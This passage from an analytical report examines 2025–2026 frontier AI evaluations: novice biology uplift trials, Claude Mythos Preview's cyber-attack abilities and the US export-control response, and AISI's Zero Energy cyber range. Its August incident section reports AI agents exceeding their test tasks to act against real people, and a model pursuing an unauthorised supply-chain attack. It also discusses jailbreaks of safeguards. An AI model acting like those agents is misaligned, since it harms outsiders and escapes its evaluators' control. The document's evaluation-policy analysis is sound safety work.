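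SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, also tested ChatGPT agent. It chose 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, and ChatGPT agent failed them too. On ten questions that required an extensive literature search, ChatGPT agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Partway through testing, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on two other tests fell below o3's.

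### What novices managed in the laboratory

Neither company had large-scale evidence on whether novices could turn a model's advice into successful laboratory work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested this with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

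On the first attempt, three of the five participants with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least as large as the first about one time in four, and one at least as large as the second about half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which made it easier for the control group to finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how a model helps, because they will rarely be large enough for conventional significance tests.

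*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger trial that CSIS cites. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. All had internet access, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. These models included Claude Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 a month earlier.

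Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without, but even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further before failing and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

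Zhang and colleagues tested novices with much the same generation of models, but on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from roughly 5 per cent to over 17. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, which was better than the virologists did.

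| Study | Novices or experts | Kind of work | Result with AI compared to internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written research tasks | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10 for accuracy, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computing tasks | Accuracy over 17%, against about 5% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory, about three days | 4 of 5 finished, against 3 of 5 |
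| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

### False alarm, early alarm or the wrong measure

One cause of the gap between the written and laboratory results is that novices get less out of a model than it can provide. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

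The other cause is that much laboratory skill is hard to put into words, and written tests cannot measure it, however difficult the questions are. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people who could use models became less confident in them, while the people who could not became more convinced that models would have helped.

The laboratory results are fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly expand what a novice could do. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with basic scientific training, and the participants fit that description well, since most were undergraduates and about four-fifths studied science or engineering. But the trial was even less sensitive than its size suggests. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the control group to finish the core tasks, and only 6.6 per cent did.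 At that rate, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether AI would help somebody obtain them.

Some researchers think the laboratory barrier is lower than these trials suggest. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis arguing that people exaggerate the importance of hands-on experience and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. They also describe experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions that an OpenAI model wrote. If robots take over more of the handwork, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less. But novices need more than accurate guidance, and those experiments did not test whether they could set up and run the robot.

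The thresholds may also focus on the wrong people. Seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and can spot bad advice. Neither laboratory trial included such people. A model could give them serious help without reaching a threshold defined by what novices can do.

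On this evidence, the 2025 decisions look more like an early alarm than a false one. The models could supply the knowledge that the tests indicated, and novices could use some of it. Laboratory skill was still missing, and nobody knew how long that would hold people back. Acting early also had fairly modest drawbacks. Anthropic expected its filters to need only moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate questions, and it wanted time to find and fix the filters' faults before the filters became essential. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the risk was plausible, although it found no strong evidence in the companies' tests that AI lets amateurs build biological weapons.

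### The price of better evidence

The 2024 study took about 310 hours of participants' time, based on median completion times. It also required background checks, specialist graders and, for the experts, a supervised site where staff confiscated phones. OpenAI called such studies expensive and said that security and the number of participants made it hard to cut costs. Expert probing is much cheaper. The seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent spent three to five hours each, and two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours questioning it.

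A large laboratory trial takes far more time and money. The 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would be around $570,000. The trial also needed a secure laboratory, an independent statistician, three adjudicators, a ten-person advisory board, and two coordinators who collected samples so that the assessors would not know who had used a model. A trial with 250 people in each group would take about 74,000 hours.

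The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session and nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. No company could hold back a model for that long to learn whether it needed safeguards, so trials like this cannot decide individual releases. They are more useful for showing how far to trust the cheaper tests, if somebody repeats them as models improve.

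The precaution has become routine at OpenAI. In August 2025 the company treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, again without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. In May 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.5 Instant, a first for its faster Instant line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, judges that model to be no more capable overall than the company's Claude Fable 5, which is reassuring only if Fable 5 is well enough protected.

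In September 2026 Chan and colleagues concluded that AI helps mainly with digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. The laboratory trials behind that conclusion used models from the summer of 2025 or earlier.

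## Claude Mythos Preview: a cyber warning and the governments that received it

Evaluators can test a model much more realistically on cyber attacks than on biology, because cyber attacks take place on computers, whereas a written biology test leaves open whether anybody could do the laboratory work. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at cyber attacks that the company would not release it to the public. By the end of June the US government had called in the heads of the banks, issued an executive order, and made Anthropic withdraw two later models, which it then allowed to return.

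### What Anthropic and AISI found

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

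*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to go beyond finding software flaws, by turning them into working attack tools and combining those tools into a complete attack. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the model's release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that uses flaws in real software, compared with 66.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Mythos Preview therefore failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

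AISI described its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

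AISI had built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test this. It simulates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so evaluators can measure how far an incomplete attempt got. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model works alone with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

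Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, although on a real network the failures might alert the owner. At the prices Anthropic set for later use by its partners, an attempt that used the whole token budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

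AISI drew the limited conclusion that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The range had no human defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty. The model also failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. But the model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so the test probably understated what it could do.

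AISI later received a newer version of the same model. It reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

### How much warning there was

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that wants a bigger budget for CAISI. It argues that the US government was still "largely unprepared" despite having "over a year of warning" that AI was approaching this level.

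There were several warnings, though IFP does not list them. Models began completing AISI's expert-level challenges around April 2025, a year before Anthropic's announcement. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its cyber alert threshold. In November AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. "Over a year" therefore slightly overstates the lead time, but officials did have about a year to see the trend.

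Governments had much less notice of how soon models would reach this level. AISI measures progress by the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, a rate that would have raised the length to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. The comparison is rough, because other models from autumn 2025 may have been stronger and AISI has timed few people on its longest tasks, but these problems are too small to explain a gap between minutes and hours.

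The best specific sign was Opus 4.6, which was on sale by February and could get halfway through The Last Ones. Shevlane and colleagues had hoped in 2023 for this kind of signal from weaker models. But two months is not long to prepare a country's defences, and AISI kept its February estimate internal until after Mythos Preview had overtaken it.

The revision from 8 to 4.7 months means governments need a larger safety margin. By the formula used earlier for Google DeepMind's alerts, a government that tests every three months and needs six months to prepare should set its alert 2.2 times below the danger threshold at the slower rate and 3.8 times below it at the faster one. Anyone still relying on the November figure would have had too small a margin even if Mythos Preview had not beaten both trends.

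The time between the announcement and the release of comparable models was also short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, and was publicly available by 12 June at the latest. A developer can monitor and block users of a model it hosts, but it loses that control once the weights are public. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched Anthropic's June model on three newer ranges. Moonshot published the weights in November, seven months after the April announcement.

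### The first responses

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to offer models of this class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

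The US government was on bad terms with Anthropic when the company warned it about Mythos Preview. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Even so, Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with US officials by the time it announced the model.

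According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force across several agencies in the days that followed, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Talking to the banks made sense because JPMorganChase was the only bank among Anthropic's named partners. But weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, had no access to the model. IFP does not explain the delay. The quarrel with Anthropic may have contributed, although other parts of the government did get access.

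Britain already had an evaluation body, AISI, with access to the model. AISI published its results and advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control who can access what, and keep thorough logs. It also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, on guidance for defenders who want to use AI. This message was clearer than the one American organisations got from their own government, but AISI could not enforce its advice.

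### The June order and the export controls

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but postponed it because of "certain aspects" he disliked. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the postponement reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

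The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had 60 days to set up classified tests of cyber ability and decide which models are capable enough to qualify (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Austin and Barsky (2026) call this a notable shift for an administration that had favoured an almost hands-off approach. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. However, the final text rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The framework for working with developers was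 due on 1 August, nearly four months after the warning.

Events overtook this timetable in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Amazon's cloud business called the first generally available model of the Mythos class (AWS, 2026). Anthropic had built it on Mythos and added safeguards to stop the public from using the underlying model's cyber abilities. The US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

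At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from accessing Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the directive apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak. Amazon, one of Anthropic's April partners, was also selling Fable 5.

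In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak, which uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its broader objection is hard to dismiss. If one narrow jailbreak is reason enough to withdraw a model, hardly any model could stay on sale, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

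The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation with the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim had been to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

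The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Both companies in effect needed the government's consent to sell a model, although the June order had ruled out a compulsory system.

### Who listened to the evaluators

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and the centre's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence, describing CAISI as only peripherally involved in the export controls and the decisions on GPT-5.6. It attributes the controls to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Citing Politico, it names seven officials who took part in the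 White House's discussions, none from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and hedges its conclusion, and CAISI's influence may have been greater than outsiders could see. CAISI researchers tested the new filter before Fable 5 returned, so they had some part in ending the controls. But the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, which makes it very hard to check whether the decisions followed the evidence. One clue is that the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

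### The clearing house proposed in 2024

In June 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) described a situation very like this one and proposed a way to handle it. Joe O'Brien and five colleagues interviewed 66 experts for the proposal, which they modelled on the way security researchers privately report software flaws. A "finder", usually the developer, would report a dangerous ability to a single government coordinator. The coordinator would identify the kind of threat and send the report to "defenders", meaning the agencies, companies and other bodies able to act on it. Each kind of threat would have a lead agency with a working group already in place, and the most severe cases would go to the president and the National Security Council.

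The researchers illustrated the process with an imaginary model that suddenly becomes much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The table compares their scenario with the events of 2026.

| Step | Scenario from 2024 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer notices the leap partway through training | Anthropic noticed it in internal testing before release |
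| Report | The developer tells one coordinator | Anthropic held talks with various officials |
| Hand-over | The coordinator tells CISA, which leads on cyber threats | The White House improvised a task force, and CISA lacked access for weeks |
| Checking | CISA confirms the result and finds it alarming | AISI tested the model and published its results, while CAISI's tests had little influence |
| Repair | Agencies and the developer search critical infrastructure for flaws | Anthropic chose more than 50 organisations to search their own software |

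The largest gap was in coordination. On paper, CAISI came closest to the coordinator's role, since it managed the voluntary testing agreements and was supposed to coordinate agencies on AI risks. But no law gave it that job or required anyone to listen to it. In 2024, an order from President Biden required developers to report some test results to another part of the Commerce Department. IAPS doubted that this requirement had a firm legal basis or would get information to the rest of the government well enough, and wanted Congress to replace it with something stronger. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

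IAPS estimated that a coordinating office of 15 people could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, less than a tenth of the value of the free usage Anthropic offered its partners. Such an office might have got CISA access sooner. It could also have given Amazon somewhere to send its jailbreak report, with specialists to assess the finding before anybody proposed a response. IAPS listed export controls among the measures a government might take after such a report, so the objection to June's controls is mainly about how the government decided on them.

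The proposal would not have solved everything, because it depends on defenders having time before attackers learn of an ability or get access to it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly in April, so it was relying on restricted access alone to give defenders that time. In the scenario, an adversary builds a similar model a year later and finds that most of the important flaws are gone. The real defenders had at most two months before a comparable model was on sale to the public, and seven months before one was free to download.

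The June order did include an AI cybersecurity clearing house. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the measures for protecting government systems and critical infrastructure. The order's early-access scheme is closer to what IAPS wanted, but it is voluntary and its classified tests cover only cyber abilities. IAPS also wanted reports on biological weapons, deception and models acting on their own. It accepted a voluntary system as a fallback if Congress did not make reporting compulsory.

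### Whether the warning worked

There is a good case that the evaluation worked as an early warning. Anthropic found the ability before release, held the model back, and gave it to people who could repair the software most at risk. By the time Anthropic made a Mythos-class model available to the public, two governments had helped test its safeguards. AISI had also independently confirmed the main result, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's claim alone. This was roughly what advocates of early warning in 2023 had hoped evaluation would make possible.

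The case that the warning failed starts with how much depended on one company. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and doing so gained little time once GPT-5.5 was on sale. The US government had no plan for responding to the warning, and its most drastic action followed a report about a single jailbreak, with little involvement from its own evaluators. On this evidence, the warning worked well inside Anthropic and fairly well in Britain, but IFP is right that Washington was unprepared.

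The aftermath may also discourage companies from issuing further warnings. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that Anthropic had itself written the legal case for export controls by presenting its product as a weapon. IAPS had warned in 2024 that fear of regulators, leaks and reputational damage gives companies reasons not to report what they find. Anthropic publicised its model's dangers more than any rival did, and then had to withdraw two models. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although it had the same score on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview.

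## The Zero Energy cyber range: the cost of building hard tests and running them safely

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company. AISI then built a series of harder cyber ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

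### A network with no planted way in

Evaluators often plant a weakness in a cyber range so that they know a solution exists, as AISI did in its earlier ranges. A model that finds a planted weakness may still be unable to break into a network whose owners have tried to close every gap, and AISI wanted to test this harder task. Its cyber team's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as a company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

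Specialists checked the design before any model attacked it. AISI worked from a threat model, which sets out how an attacker might try to get in. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Such a review can find weaknesses in a plan but miss mistakes people make in carrying it out.

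The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, management and research. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity. A model starts with a connection to the network but no user account, and must gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

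| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra was also meant to have twelve runs, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, used about $50 of computing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

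Failures are hard to interpret when a test has no planted solution. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the ability or the network was impossible to break into. The two Astra models did break in, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is evidence that the older model was weaker.

### What the result supports

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as early warning requires, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

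A more serious limitation is that Zero Energy had no human defenders. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody investigated suspicious activity or tried to throw the intruder out. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days, which might have given an alert security team time to notice it. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded at 52 per cent of evasion tasks, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into systems but apparently no better at avoiding detection, and Zero Energy mostly tested the ability to break in.

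A router configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks from outside, but much better evidence about what a model can do once it has internal access, which real attackers often get with a stolen password or a deceptive email.

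Some of the other simplifications made the attack easier and some made it harder. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly with the simulation software, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. On the other hand, the network was small, with no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, neglected systems that many companies keep running. The company also ran everything on its own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services, so the same methods may not work as well against them.

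Even with these caveats, the result supports AISI's main conclusion that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help" by routes nobody had planted for them. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The configuration error can't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

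Zero Energy was much better defended than The Last Ones, but it was missing updates and had no security team, which left it well short of the best defence available. The result therefore does not show that every network is vulnerable. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

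### What the NCSC did with it

The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which presented frontier models' progress as a change in the risk facing every organisation. The agency told organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Reducing exposure is the more useful advice against a model that can find new flaws itself, because it also helps against unknown flaws, while patches only fix those somebody has already found.

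This handover from evaluators to defenders was quick, partly because the NCSC had worked on the range and did not need it explained. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. But the public warning about the Zero Energy result came roughly two weeks after the launch, and until then organisations depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

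They did have one earlier signal, because at launch OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, the level above "High" in its system. Constantin reports that AISI's results support this rating for both Astra models. An official warning with practical advice probably reaches more people than a rating in a developer's launch documents, so it would have been better to publish the two together.

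### Five months to build, hours to solve

GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours, less than 0.5% of the roughly 3,600 hours in five months. The difference in money is probably large too. Twelve runs at a median of $168 and eleven at $429 come to roughly $7,000, not counting the failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol. If five specialists worked on the range full-time, each costing $150,000 a year with overheads, their five months would cost about $310,000, more than 40 times as much as the runs. That would be $31,000 per model if the range gave useful results for ten models, and over $100,000 per model if it did so for only three.

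More computing power would therefore do little to relieve the shortage of hard tests. People who can design a realistic network and defend it well are scarce, and security companies want to hire them too.

A test that every new model passes can no longer show how far ability has grown. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 74 to 100 per cent, and a much stronger successor would get the same score. Irregular's older network attack tasks were too easy to show how far apart two earlier models were. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent on them and GPT-6 Astra 100 per cent, but on Zero Energy GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score.

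Zero Energy went from too hard for one model to too easy for the next. No model has yet solved it in some attempts and failed in others. Success rates in that middle range are the most informative and give the best warning of future abilities. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended tests of varying difficulty for this reason.

AISI can still compare models by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 times cheaper. But faster computers or lower prices could produce the same gains without the model being more capable, and once an attack costs $168, making it cheaper adds little danger.

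Evaluators can also replace the material in an old test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have encountered the older vulnerabilities in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the rebuilt version can still measure progress, but it will need regular rebuilding as its vulnerabilities age.

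Evaluators building a cyber range have to guess how capable models will be when it is finished, which in this case takes five months. The formula used earlier for alert thresholds gives a rough estimate of how hard the range must be. If ability doubles every d months and the range should stay unsolved for s months after it is finished, its difficulty must be 2^((5 + s)/d) times what the best model can manage when work begins.

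| Ability doubles every | Unsolved on completion | Unsolved 6 months later | Unsolved 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate in November 2025) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 4.7 months (its estimate in February 2026) | 2.1 | 5.1 | 12 |
| 3 months (illustrative) | 3.2 | 13 | 51 |

At the February rate, a range has to be twice as hard as current models can manage just to be unsolved when it opens. An evaluator who assumed the November rate and wanted the range to last six months would make it 2.6 times as hard as current models can manage, but at the February rate models would catch up about a month and a half after it opened. The calculation treats difficulty as a single smooth scale, which is not how it works in real networks, but it helps explain how a competent team can spend five months building a test that models solve the first time it is used.

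Evaluators should keep several ranges of different difficulty in use and start building the next before models solve the current one. If they instead aimed 12 or 50 times higher, every model would fail for a long time and they would learn nothing about which was closest. Upgrading an existing range can sometimes cost less than building a new one. AISI could make Zero Energy harder by correcting the router, restoring the missing protection and adding defenders who respond to the attack. The range would then test evasion, where Irregular's results suggest models still have plenty of room for improvement.

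### The August incident and the pause in testing

The five months the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent on the range included making it secure. By the time models attacked it, AISI had already seen a cyber test go badly wrong. In that test, which AISI reported in August, it had given AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access against targets outside the test, taking "sustained action against real people".

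Other organisations had similar trouble. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain, the outside software that organisations build into their own.

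Evaluators therefore need to know what a model tends to do even when they are only testing what it can do, especially when they have told it to act like an attacker and removed its safeguards.

AISI promised to make three changes before restarting its highest-risk cyber evaluations: control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations in real time, and reconsider the design of the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on this with the NCSC's support, and they also changed how AISI makes decisions about risk during a test. AISI had made all three changes by the restart on 1 October, though it described them as the first phase of the work.

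Tighter control can make a test less realistic and cause it to miss dangerous abilities. A model without internet access cannot look up documentation or download tools, so it may fail at a task that it could complete for a real attacker who gave it access. Evaluators can copy useful websites and tools into the closed network, but choosing them takes extra work, and the model may still need one that was left out.

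Monitoring adds to the cost. If the median times are typical, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy lasted about 650 hours in total. Watching them all would take one person more than 17 working weeks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra within four days, so several runs must have overlapped, and some must have continued overnight. Software can do most of the watching, but someone with the authority to stop a run has to be available at any hour.

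The pause lasted between one and two months. Google DeepMind has released a main model every 47 days on average, so a developer could easily release one while the riskiest tests were suspended. A pause also lengthens the interval between tests. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a two-month pause raises the safety margin needed from the 3.8 calculated earlier to 5.1. A government that set its alert without allowing for interruptions could therefore have too little time to respond, even though the tests and the threshold were sound.

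AISI was right to stop, because a programme meant to protect people cannot keep attacking them. But the pause removed the tests most likely to detect a dangerous cyber ability while developers kept building models. A warning system needs a way to cover such gaps. A second evaluator could take over the riskiest tests, but it would need a different environment, because evaluators that share an unsafe design may all have to stop at once. Governments could also ask developers to delay releases until testing resumes, although AISI has no power to require this.

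### How long a warning lasts

The gap between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks is roughly how long defenders have before a model with a new ability is free to download. The AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that this gap was four to seven months, based on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI combines several cyber benchmarks into an index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 four to five months after Mythos 5's release, which also fits the July estimate, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Neither open-weight model completed AISI's hardest range, so the ability the Astra models showed had apparently not yet spread.

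This comparison also gives a range a second use once it has become too easy for the leading models. Zero Energy may no longer separate one new OpenAI model from the next, but it can still show when an open-weight model first reaches the same level. The $310,000 in the example would then pay for a measurement of warning time as well as a few weeks of information about the leading models.

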